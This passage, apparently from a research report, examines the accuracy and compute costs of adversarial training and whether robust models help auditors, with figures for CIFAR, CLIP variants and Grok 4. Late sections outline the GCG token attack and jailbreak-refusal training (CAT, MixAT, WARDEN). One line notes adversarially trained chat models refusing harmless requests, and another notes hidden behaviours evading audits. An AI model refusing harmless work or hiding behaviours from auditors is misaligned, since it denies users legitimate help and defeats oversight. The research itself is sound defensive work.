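Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly, using saliency maps. They trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks of increasing strength and used each network's loss gradient to rank the pixels of every image by importance. To check a ranking, they removed the top pixels from all the images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A large fall meant that the gradient had found pixels that mattered. They also tried removing the lowest-ranked pixels instead, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good.

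Training against stronger attacks generally produced better rankings and lower clean accuracy. Across the networks, the rankings got worse almost steadily as clean accuracy rose. The one exception was the plain gradient in the second test, for networks trained against attacks that limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

This is a correlation in small networks, the best of which was only 73.6% accurate with ordinary training. It doesn't prove that getting a better map requires losing accuracy. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave better rankings from the same networks without reducing their accuracy. A developer who combined a milder attack with a better tool might therefore get an equally good map with a smaller loss of accuracy. These experiments did not test whether the same is true of SAEs and circuits.

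### Is the loss inevitable?

The invented task has a trade-off because an attacked input from one class can look exactly like an ordinary input from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real images overlap in this way. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the most similar training image with a different label. Even in the closest pair, some pixel differed by 54 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, while the usual attack can change a pixel by at most 8. The gaps in the three other datasets were also at least three times the usual attack limit, once the researchers had set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

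When classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust by giving each image the label of the nearest class. An attack that moves an image by less than half the gap between classes leaves it nearest to its own class, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

However, this ideal classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class. Real training has to generalise from examples, which adversarial training does badly. On CIFAR-10, the researchers' ordinarily trained network had 93.8% accuracy on clean test images, and their adversarially trained one had 83.5%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, so it had enough capacity to fit them, but what it learned did not fully carry over to new images.

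Better training methods recovered some of the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust network's clean accuracy to 85.2%. On photographs of house numbers, a related method with dropout came within 1.5 points of ordinary training. Extra unlabelled data can also improve the trade-off, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026).

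Recent theory supports the view that the loss is avoidable in principle. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems with a classifier flexible enough to draw any boundary between the classes. They proved that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget ε moves the boundary only slightly, by at most a multiple of ε if the best boundary is smooth and of √ε if it has corners.

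That result concerns distance, though, not the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong. The version for limited data also needs on the order of (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where ε is the budget, d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is already 10²⁰ examples for ten dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Morris and colleagues describe Preetum Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity, not with accuracy. On this account, a simple classifier loses accuracy under adversarial training because it can't draw the more complicated boundary that a robust solution needs. A developer could then avoid the loss by using a more complex model, but this may not suit an auditor either, because added complexity makes a model harder to audit.

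In this argument, "simple" means that a classifier is of a restricted type, such as linear, not that it is easy to interpret. Still, the argument fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that networks with spare capacity often gained features under adversarial training. Those networks may have kept more of their accuracy because they did not become simpler.

### How large is the loss in image classifiers?

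Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying how an ordinary version of the same network would do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 robust image classifiers by looking up the accuracy of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The average differences were:

| Dataset and attack | Average loss of clean accuracy | Loss where the architecture matches exactly |
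|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel may change by 8 of 255 steps | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, weaker limit on the total change | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel may change by 8 steps | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel may change by 4 steps | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages include some old models, and the newest date from 2024. The ten most robust models in the first row averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all models in that row. Only two of the robust models did better than the matched ordinary network, both by about 0.4 points. The figures for ordinary networks come from different papers and training recipes, so the differences for individual models are approximate.

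The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the most informative for a general-purpose model. The images are the same size and the attack has the same budget, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, and the loss in ordinary accuracy is about twice as large. Telling more classes apart may require finer details, which an attacker can easily disturb. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class, so the number of classes may not fully explain the larger loss. A language model makes far more distinctions than either kind of classifier, but it also learns from far more data, so these figures can't be scaled up to predict how much performance it would lose.

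### What happens to a model with broad knowledge?

OpenAI's CLIP resembles a frontier model more closely than a classifier trained for one dataset does. It learned to match images with captions by training on about 400 million pairs. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match. It can do many tasks this way without further training, so researchers can test how much of that general ability survives adversarial training.

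TeCoA and FARE both adversarially fine-tune an already trained CLIP model on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the model to match attacked images with the right labels, while FARE uses no labels and is designed to preserve the original model's internal features. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a more compute-intensive approach, training its model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images throughout its original training on about a billion captioned web images.

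They compared the clean accuracy of these models on a wide range of tests. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers, ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The TeCoA and FARE models here were trained against changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel.

| Test | OpenAI CLIP, standard resolution | TeCoA | FARE | OpenAI CLIP, higher resolution | OpenCLIP | ΔCLIP |
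|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | none | none | from the start |
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 77.5% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 71.7% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.0% | 78.2% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
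| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 61.4% | 62.3% | 37.8% |

TeCoA and FARE started from the standard-resolution CLIP model. TeCoA lost less than one point on ImageNet but 51 on ImageNet-A and 40 on classifying car models. A developer who tested it only on ImageNet would have thought that adversarial training barely hurt performance. With half the perturbation budget, TeCoA beat the original on ImageNet, with 80.1%, but its ImageNet-A score was still less than half the original's. The smaller budget raised FARE's ImageNet-A score from 23.7%, the figure in the table, to 40.6%. A developer who only wanted a more legible model, and didn't need to stop a strong attacker, might be able to use a smaller budget and lose less performance.

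ΔCLIP kept much more of its general ability. Its ImageNet score was within two points of the score for the higher-resolution CLIP, which processes images of the same size. On ImageNet-A, it was 31 points behind, but that gap is poor evidence of how much adversarial training reduces performance, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on public data, scored about the same as ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on OpenAI's private data tend to do well on ImageNet-A.

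Adversarial training may still have lowered ΔCLIP's ordinary performance, despite its good scores. ΔCLIP is larger than either of the ordinary models and was trained on different data, including machine-written captions. The comparison includes no ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, and such a model might have done considerably better. A fair conclusion is that a developer can train a robust model that is roughly as good as an older, smaller ordinary one.

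The loss is clearest on EuroSAT, a satellite image benchmark. The three ordinary models scored 61–63% despite their different training data, while the three adversarially trained models scored 18–38%. Satellite images of different kinds of land may differ mainly in fine texture, which a small attack can easily disrupt, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers also built versions of LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image processing with a language model to answer questions about pictures. These allow a somewhat better-controlled comparison. The version using ΔCLIP for image processing scored 75.9% on a general question-answering test. Further adversarial training while the model learned to follow instructions reduced this to 74.1% with a budget of 4 steps and 69.4% with 8. Some other training details also changed, but the larger budget clearly lowered the score more.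 The same instruction training with an ordinary CLIP model gave an unusable result.

### Forgetting, or the price of robustness?

Much of the damage to TeCoA and FARE may come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset rather than from robustness itself, in which case a developer could avoid it. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replacing the parts of an ordinary CLIP model with the matching parts of FARE, one after another, starting at the input. On one dataset, replacing the first layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the next component, the first attention block, raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers made little difference.

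On ImageNet, which FARE was trained on, replacing the early layers raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, the usual trade-off. On pictures of flowers, which were not in its training data, both kinds of accuracy fell as the replacement went deeper, because the deeper layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet. Nie and colleagues then left CLIP's weights unchanged and added a blur filter and a small fixed component near the input. Across 16 benchmarks, this gave an average clean accuracy 10.8 points higher than FARE's and a robust accuracy 4.4 points higher.

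Broader training data also seems to help. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on a million images and captions from the web instead of labelled ImageNet pictures. They report better results than earlier methods across 14 datasets, and further gains from more web data. The method in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) still fine-tunes on ImageNet, but its clean accuracy is on average 2.5% above FARE's. So better methods can reduce the worst losses in the table. A frontier developer would presumably use broad data too, and should expect less forgetting than with TeCoA or FARE.

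But a model that becomes robust with little loss of accuracy may not become easier to interpret. Nie and colleagues found that the output of FARE's first attention block barely depended on the image. They compared the block's output for a blank white picture with its outputs for 500 random images, and the average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. For ordinary CLIP, the average was 0.37. FARE's attention in that block often fell on empty background instead of the object.

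This filters out an attacker's noise before it can spread, so the deeper layers, which combine information into concepts, don't need to change. They would then be no easier to interpret than before. Nie and colleagues did not look for features or circuits, so this is only an inference from which layers provide the robustness. But it means that we have no reason to expect a method to help an auditor just because it preserves accuracy.

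### Which knowledge goes missing?

A model can lose a rare skill completely with little change in its average score. If one input in a thousand requires the skill, losing it lowers the average by a tenth of a percentage point. Yang and colleagues warned of a similar problem with rare classes of images and suggested that developers aim to preserve accuracy on each class separately. In Elimadi's toy models, which are an extreme case, 70% of the features could vanish with a loss of about 0.3% of the signal.

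The features that disappeared in the toy models were weak ones. All the features in that experiment were equally common, so it doesn't show that a robust language model would forget obscure facts first. A language model might rarely need a particular fact but represent it strongly when it comes up, and such a fact could well survive. Elimadi leaves open whether training can reduce the mixing of features without losing important ones.

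Adversarial training may harm fine distinctions more than broad ones. TeCoA lost 40 points on car models but only 5 on a test with broad object categories. In GPT-2 Small, adversarial training hardly affected the choice between "Anna" and "Tom" but weakened the comparison of two-digit numbers. A speculative explanation is that the model represents numbers such as 31 and 33 by similar vectors, so an attack can make the model confuse them more easily than two names. However, ΔCLIP is evidence against a general rule, because it was very good at telling car models apart.

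None of these measurements comes from a frontier language model, so the size of the loss in those models is unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to test many narrow skills one by one rather than rely on overall benchmark scores, and compare the robust model with an ordinary one trained for just as long on the same data. The developer would also have to distinguish lost knowledge from other damage, such as the tendency of some adversarially trained chat models to refuse harmless requests.

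Missing features could also make an audit misleading. Suppose a developer trained a robust copy of a model for auditors to inspect but released the ordinary version. A hidden behaviour that depended on a feature the copy had dropped could be present in the released model but absent from the copy. To rely on the audit, the developer would have to release the robust model and accept its weaker performance.

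## How much extra compute does training against iterative attacks need?

Adversarial training lowers performance and also takes extra compute, because an attack has to be run on the model before every update. With the ten-step attack that Elimadi used on GPT-2 Small, each training step takes about 8.7 times as much compute as an ordinary one. But for a frontier model, the total depends mostly on how much of the training is adversarial. Rough calculations for Grok 4, a large model from xAI, put the extra cost between $5,000 and $3.8 billion.

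### Counting passes through the network

The compute multiplier is the compute for one adversarial training step divided by the compute for one ordinary step. It is easiest to work out in units of one forward pass, in which the network turns its input into an output.

An ordinary step takes about 3 units of compute, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of the same size per layer. One calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which is used to update them. The other calculates how the loss depends on the layer's input, which is used to compute the gradients for the previous layer. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it estimates training compute, uses the same ratio. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter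 for each token, so training takes about 6.

An attack changes the input and leaves the weights alone, so it doesn't need the weight gradients. Its backward pass costs only 1 unit, and a whole attack step costs 2. After K attack steps, the program updates the weights on the attacked input at the usual cost of 3:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{2K + 3}{3}$$

For ten attack steps, that is 23/3, or about 7.7.

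An attack step doesn't use weight gradients, so it needs less compute than a full training step. It is easy to overestimate the total as 11 times that of ordinary training by counting each of the ten attack steps as a full training step and then adding the update. But a carelessly written program that computes the unused gradients and discards them does use 11 times as much compute.

The multiplier also depends on the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in their training program for image classifiers. They used a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. With a ten-step attack, each training step took 27 units of compute, 9 times as much as an ordinary step. The attack took 20 units, plus 1 to compute the clean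 output that it moves the network's output away from. Computing the loss took 2 units, for a forward pass on each version, and the backward pass through both took 4. Reusing the first clean output would save one unit.

Elimadi's loss also combines clean and attacked text. If the program computes both parts on the same text, it uses 20 units for the attack, 3 for the attacked text and 3 for the clean text, so the multiplier is 26/3, or about 8.7.

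| Attack steps (K) | Units, attacked input only | Multiplier | Units, clean and attacked input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 26 | 8.7 |

These formulas don't include the perturbation budget or the weight on the attacked text. Choosing a smaller budget to preserve performance therefore saves no compute unless it also allows fewer attack steps.

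### Does the count match real training runs?

In an early run, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT on Wikipedia for a million steps, using a one-step embedding-space attack in the second half. They wrote in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* that an adversarial step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary one, which could mean either 1.5 or 2.5 times as long.

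The comparison model, an ordinary BERT, could train for 1.6 million steps in roughly the same time as the adversarial run. That run had 500,000 ordinary steps and 500,000 adversarial ones, so the adversarial steps took about as long as 1.1 million ordinary steps, or 2.2 times as long each. The table gives 2.7 for one attack step with a mixed loss. The measured time may be lower because some work, such as updating the weights once the gradients are known, takes equally long with or without an attack. Because only half of the steps were adversarial, the whole run took about 1.6 times as long as the same number of ordinary steps.

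The adversarially trained BERT also scored higher on ordinary tests than the comparison model, for example 90.8 against 89.6 on a reading comprehension benchmark. So adversarial training doesn't always reduce a language model's performance, and here it was a better use of the time than additional ordinary training. But the attack was extremely mild, changing each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, so the result may not hold for attacks as strong as Elimadi's. The researchers also did not examine whether the model had become easier to interpret.

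Wang and colleagues showed that adversarial training from scratch is feasible on a much larger scale. They note that it often adds 5 to 10 times the original compute, which corresponds to about 7 to 15 attack steps under the formula. They kept the extra compute for ΔCLIP well below that by using few attack steps and starting with small images. They trained the model on 5.12 billion samples at low resolution with two attack steps, 512 million at medium resolution with three, and 128 million at full resolution with four.

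If the compute for a pass is proportional to the area of the image, the compute multiplier for the whole run was about 2.7. This figure covers only the image half of the model, because Wang and colleagues trained the text half beforehand on clean data. The adversarial run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's chips.

### Why attacks on actual text cost more

All of these attacks adjust numbers, either pixel values or embeddings. An attacker who can only enter text has to find actual tokens, which takes far more compute. A gradient step on an embedding usually ends at a point that matches no token. The nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient is a poor guide to its effect, so the attack has to test candidates by running the model on them.

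GCG, a well-known attack of this kind described in *MixAT* (2025), repeatedly improves a string of tokens at the end of a prompt. If the string has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, there are about a million ways to change a single token. The attack might run for 100 rounds, each time using one gradient to pick 100 promising changes, testing each with a forward pass, and keeping the best one.

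Each round takes 102 units of compute, so the full attack takes 10,200. With the update included, one training step takes about 3,400 times as much compute as an ordinary step, compared with 7.7 times for a ten-step embedding-space attack. These round numbers are only illustrative, and the true figure depends on how long and how widely the program searches. But the difference is in line with *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024), which describes embedding-space attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient. The more recent *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* calls training against token attacks "often impractical" because of the compute it requires.

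Developers can often avoid that extra compute. Xhonneux and Günnemann found that robustness to embedding-space attacks can carry over to attacks that use real tokens, so even a developer concerned with security may not need to search for tokens at every step. A developer concerned with auditing has even less reason to, since Elimadi's gains came from an embedding-space attack alone.

### Costs that the multiplier misses

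Each step of an attack starts from the result of the last, so the steps have to run one after another. A ten-step attack and the update take 22 passes in sequence, compared with two for an ordinary training step. With more chips, a developer can split up the text in each batch, but the sixth attack step still can't start until the fifth has finished. On the same chips, a 100-day training run would take about 870 days at a multiplier of 8.7. Runs that long make little sense while chips and algorithms are improving quickly, because a developer could start later and still finish sooner. Epoch AI has used those trends to estimate the longest run worth doing.

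Memory is less of a problem than compute. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but the program can discard them after each attack step, so ten steps don't need ten times the memory. Processing clean and attacked text together roughly doubles the activations the program has to store, but it can avoid this by processing them separately and adding the gradients.

Adversarial training may also need more steps. CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, contains only 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust classifier on 300 million artificial ones, using more than 10²¹ operations. That is at least a fortieth of the compute used to train the language model Llama 7B on about a trillion tokens, estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token. However, Bartoldson and colleagues wanted the highest robust accuracy they could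 get, and a developer interested in auditing might be able to stop much earlier.

The developer also has to find settings that work. Each of Elimadi's six adversarial copies of GPT-2 Small took 8.7 times as much compute to train as the ordinary one, so together they took 52 times as much.

A frontier developer would presumably test settings on smaller models first, but even those experiments can be expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% of it going to the final training runs of released models. If many of the other experiments also had to use adversarial training, it could add more to their cost than to the cost of the final run.

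Reinforcement learning changes the count because the model also has to write the responses it trains on, and it learns from the scores they receive. Suppose it writes one response to each short prompt. Writing takes 1 unit, since each new token requires a forward pass, and the update takes 3, for a total of 4. If the program attacks the model only during the update, ten attack steps raise the total to 24 units, a multiplier of 6. But the attack may depend on how each change to the prompt affects what the model writes. The model then has to write a new response after every attack step, which raises the total to 34 units and the multiplier to 8.5.

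Even these figures are a poor guide to training time, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assumed that, at two Chinese developers, pre-training reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. An attack that makes the model write more could therefore increase training time by a larger percentage than it increases the number of operations.

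### Three bills for a frontier model

Grok 4 is a useful example because there is an unusually detailed public estimate of its training cost. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures are quite uncertain because they rely largely on vague public statements from xAI.

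There are at least three very different ways in which a developer could train such a model adversarially:

- Throughout pre-training, the main stage of training on huge amounts of text. This example uses a ten-step embedding-space attack and a mixed loss, with a multiplier of 8.7.
- In a further stage after ordinary pre-training, with the same attack and loss, on 1% as many tokens as in pre-training.
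- On one narrow task, using 0.001% of the pre-training compute in total. That share comes from research on how robustness changes with model size.

The table gives the extra cost of each. These are calculations based on Epoch AI's estimates, not costs that any developer has reported.

| Adversarial training | Extra compute, relative to the original run | Extra H100-hours | Extra electricity | Extra cost |
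|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pre-training | 7.7 times | 1.9 billion | 2,400 GWh | $3.8 billion |
| Further stage on 1% of the token count | 8.7% | 21 million | 27 GWh | $42 million |
| Narrow task, 0.001% of pre-training compute | 0.001% | 2,500 | 0.003 GWh | $4,900 |

For simplicity, the table treats the entire $490 million as the cost of pre-training. That estimate covers all of Grok 4's training, including reinforcement learning, so the true costs would be somewhat lower than those in the table. They would probably be higher for newer models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold each year and the cost of training 3.5-fold.

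The $3.8 billion for adversarial pre-training is about three quarters of what OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024. Developers' budgets have grown quickly since then, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year. Enough hardware also exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If it ran as efficiently as Grok 4's original training run, it could repeat that run in about a week, or do an adversarial version in about two months.

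But a developer with that much compute could train a much larger ordinary model instead. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 16 months to grow by a factor of 8.7. A developer who trained adversarially throughout pre-training would therefore be about 16 months behind in the compute available for ordinary learning, in addition to any direct loss of performance.

The compute for narrow training would probably cost less than the engineers' time. However, there is little reason to expect narrow training to make a whole model easier to interpret. It might simplify the part of the model that handles the chosen task, but Abbas and colleagues' results on refusal cast doubt even on that.

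The further stage on 1% of the token count most resembles the training that produced Elimadi's interpretability gains, because both start from a finished model. But by the counting rule above, each adversarially trained copy of GPT-2 Small needed only about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and Grok 4 needed nearly 80 million times as many.

The 1% figure is also an assumption. Elimadi used a billion tokens, or about eight for each of GPT-2 Small's parameters. Llama 7B's pre-training used about 150 tokens per parameter, so 1% of that would be 1.5 per parameter. If a larger model also needed eight, and its pre-training used as many tokens per parameter as Llama 7B's, the further stage would need 5.4% as many tokens as pre-training. That would raise the extra compute from 8.7% to 47% of pre-training, or about $230 million for a model that cost as much as Grok 4.

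The amount of text might not need to grow with the model at all. A billion tokens is 0.01% of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run, and adversarial training on that much text would cost about $400,000. Elimadi tried only one amount of text, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these figures is closer to what a frontier model would need.

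## Do cheaper forms of adversarial training work, and would they still help an auditor?

Using a ten-step attack, each training step takes about 8.7 times as much compute, so researchers have looked for adversarial training methods that use less. Several work well as defences, but there is much less evidence that they would help an auditor. For image classifiers, that evidence consists of a few pictures. The one attempt at one-step training on a small language model failed. The methods for larger language models mainly teach them to refuse harmful requests, which may leave the rest of the model unchanged.

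### Using each gradient twice

An attack needs the gradient for the input, and a weight update needs the gradients for the weights. One backward pass can compute both, but PGD training uses separate passes. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, made every backward pass do both jobs:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images, then do one forward and one backward pass.
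2. Use the weight gradients to update the network and the input gradient to update the perturbation, keeping it within the budget.
3. Repeat this on the same batch, for example eight times in all, so that the attack can build up.
4. Move on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Each repetition takes about as long as an ordinary training step. To keep the total training time the same, the researchers made an eighth as many passes through the dataset. On CIFAR-10, free training took 785 minutes, ordinary training 780 and seven-step PGD training 5,418. The free-trained network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained one.

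Free training did less well on ImageNet with a budget of 4 brightness steps. Two-step PGD training took 3.5 times as long but produced a network about four percentage points more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Free training nearly closed that gap when the network had 152 layers instead of 50, and it was still faster than PGD training of the 50-layer network, but an auditor would have three times as many layers to examine.

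The repetition is a bigger problem for language models, which are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. With eight repetitions, the same compute covers an eighth as much text. Covering all of it takes as much compute as eight ordinary steps per batch, which is hardly less than with a ten-step attack. The model gets eight updates from each batch, but it probably learns less from repeated text than from new text. Shafahi and colleagues found that heavy repetition lowered an image classifier's accuracy even without an attack.

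They also briefly checked interpretability by altering nine images with a budget nearly four times as large as the one used in training. With both free and PGD training, the altered images came to resemble the classes that the network mistook them for. Free training therefore preserved the visual sign that first drew attention to robust networks, but the researchers did not look for features or circuits. Free training is still used as a substitute for PGD training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), so researchers could look for features and circuits in existing kinds of networks.

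### One step from a random start

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to the single-step attack, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. Its main change was to start the attack from a random point. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the budget is 8. The program first moves the pixel to a random value within the budget, say 103. It then adds or subtracts 10, depending on the sign of the gradient, which gives 113 or 93. A result of 113 exceeds the budget, so the program reduces it to the limit of 108. Finally, it updates the model's weights using the altered image.

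The method became known for training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD method. But most of that difference came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up other kinds of training too. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD training and free training each took about 17 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, so the one-step attack itself made training a little under three times as fast.

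Training time also depends on how the program is written. One pass through the data took 13 seconds with free training, 25 with the one-step attack and 105 with seven-step PGD. A free step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so the one-step attack took about 2 times as long as ordinary training and seven-step PGD about 8 times. Counting only the necessary computation, the multipliers would be 1.7 and 5.7, so these programs were probably computing weight gradients during the attack and discarding them.

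PGD training still produced the more robust network when it had more time, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while fast training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52. The two networks had the same robust accuracy, but the fast network's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Wong and colleagues did not test whether their networks were easier to interpret.

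### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the weak attack used in training but not a stronger one. When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the unaltered image, the network had 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. The same failure occurred with a random start when they used a step size of 16 instead of 10.

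A one-step attack computes the gradient once, at its starting point, and moves the full distance in that direction. This works only if the loss keeps rising roughly linearly over that distance. During training, the network can change so that the gradient at the starting point no longer points toward inputs that fool it. The one-step attack then fails and the training loss falls, but PGD, which recomputes its direction at each of several smaller steps, still succeeds.

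Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network needs to train on changes of every size. In both of their failed versions, nearly every pixel in the example would end at exactly 92 or 108, so the network would never train on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects that explanation and argues that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a straight line is a better approximation over a shorter distance. It also reports that the random start stops working when the budget is large. With a budget of 16, one-step training reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

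The second explanation is more encouraging for auditing, because a developer with no particular attacker in mind can choose a small perturbation budget, where a one-step attack is most reliable.

There are several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** The program regularly runs PGD on a small batch and stops training when robust accuracy collapses. This rescued the two failed CIFAR-10 runs to about 39% and 40% robust accuracy, but their clean accuracy was only 71%, because training had ended so soon.
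- **Taking a smaller step.** With a budget of 8, a step of 4 avoided the collapse in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023).
- **Adding a penalty to the loss.** *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a penalty that makes the one-step attack stronger, for cases in which a random start isn't enough.
- **Reusing old perturbations.** The program can store the perturbation for each image and start from it on the next pass through the data, as in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). This takes extra memory, and it would be of little use for text that a model sees only once.

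The problem is still open enough that *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast training, uses plain one-step training as a baseline for judging how well other methods avoid the collapse.

It has also happened in a language model. Before settling on ten attack steps, Elimadi tried to train a GPT-2-style model from scratch with a one-step embedding-space attack. The model's loss was 1.20 nats under the attack used in training and 24.70 under ten-step PGD. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model did far worse than chance under the stronger attack.

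The low loss should also have been a warning. Models of this size usually have a loss of around 3 nats on ordinary web text, and an attack should raise it. The loss may have been low because the model learned to infer the correct next token from the perturbation, which the program computes using that token. Elimadi did not investigate this possibility or report any interpretability tests on the failed model.

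Even a developer who cares only about auditing has reason to run a strong attack on the finished model. Without that check, the developer could pay for adversarial training and get a model that had only learned to defeat one weak attack.

### Starting with small images and weak attacks

Another way to save compute is to do most of the training with weak attacks on small images, then finish with stronger attacks on larger ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) did this in two stages. Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP the same way in three stages, with two to four attack steps and images 112, 224 and 336 pixels wide. They also doubled the perturbation budget for the last stage, which used only about 2% of the training samples.

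If compute is proportional to the area of an image, using full-size images and four attack steps throughout would have taken about 8.5 times as much compute. The small images cut compute about sixfold, and would do the same for ordinary training. Using fewer attack steps in the early stages reduced compute by only about a quarter.

Text can't be shrunk the way images can, so language models can't get the same savings. A smaller photograph still shows the whole scene, but shortening a passage removes some of its content. A developer could instead use fewer attack steps early on, or wait until late in training to start the attacks. Liu and colleagues delayed the attacks by training BERT normally for the first half of the run, and Elimadi waited even longer, starting from a finished model.

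But the late stage may depend on the early ones, because Wang and colleagues got adversarial instruction training to work with ΔCLIP but not with ordinary CLIP. That experiment tested attacks on images, so it doesn't show that a language model would need early adversarial training.

The only hint about interpretability here is visual. The researchers altered images to make their robust model output the sentence "Sell your stocks" and a warning about a market crash. With a large attack budget, parts of the words seemed to appear in the altered images. This suggests that an attacker had to give the model something a person could recognise, much as with free training, but we learn little from it about the model's internal computation.

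### Teaching language models to refuse under attack

Most adversarial training of larger language models has a narrower purpose than Elimadi's. It is meant to stop people from getting harmful answers by rewording a request or adding strange text to it. In the embedding-space method of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, known as CAT, each training example has a harmful request x, a safe response y and a harmful response ŷ. The program shifts the vectors for the request by an amount δ that makes the harmful response more likely. It then updates the model to reduce

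$$\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f_{\theta}(y \mid x+\delta)$$

where f is the probability the model gives to a response. The update makes the harmful response less likely and the safe one more likely, even with the shift in place. If that were the whole loss, the model could learn to refuse everything, so CAT also trains it on ordinary instructions. A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary instructions and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original version.

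MixAT adds attacks on real text, such as reworded requests, to the embedding-space attack. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO.

Their own method, WARDEN, tries to get more out of the same attacks. CAT gives every attacked example the same weight, while WARDEN gives more to the ones the model handles worst:

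$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\tau)}$$

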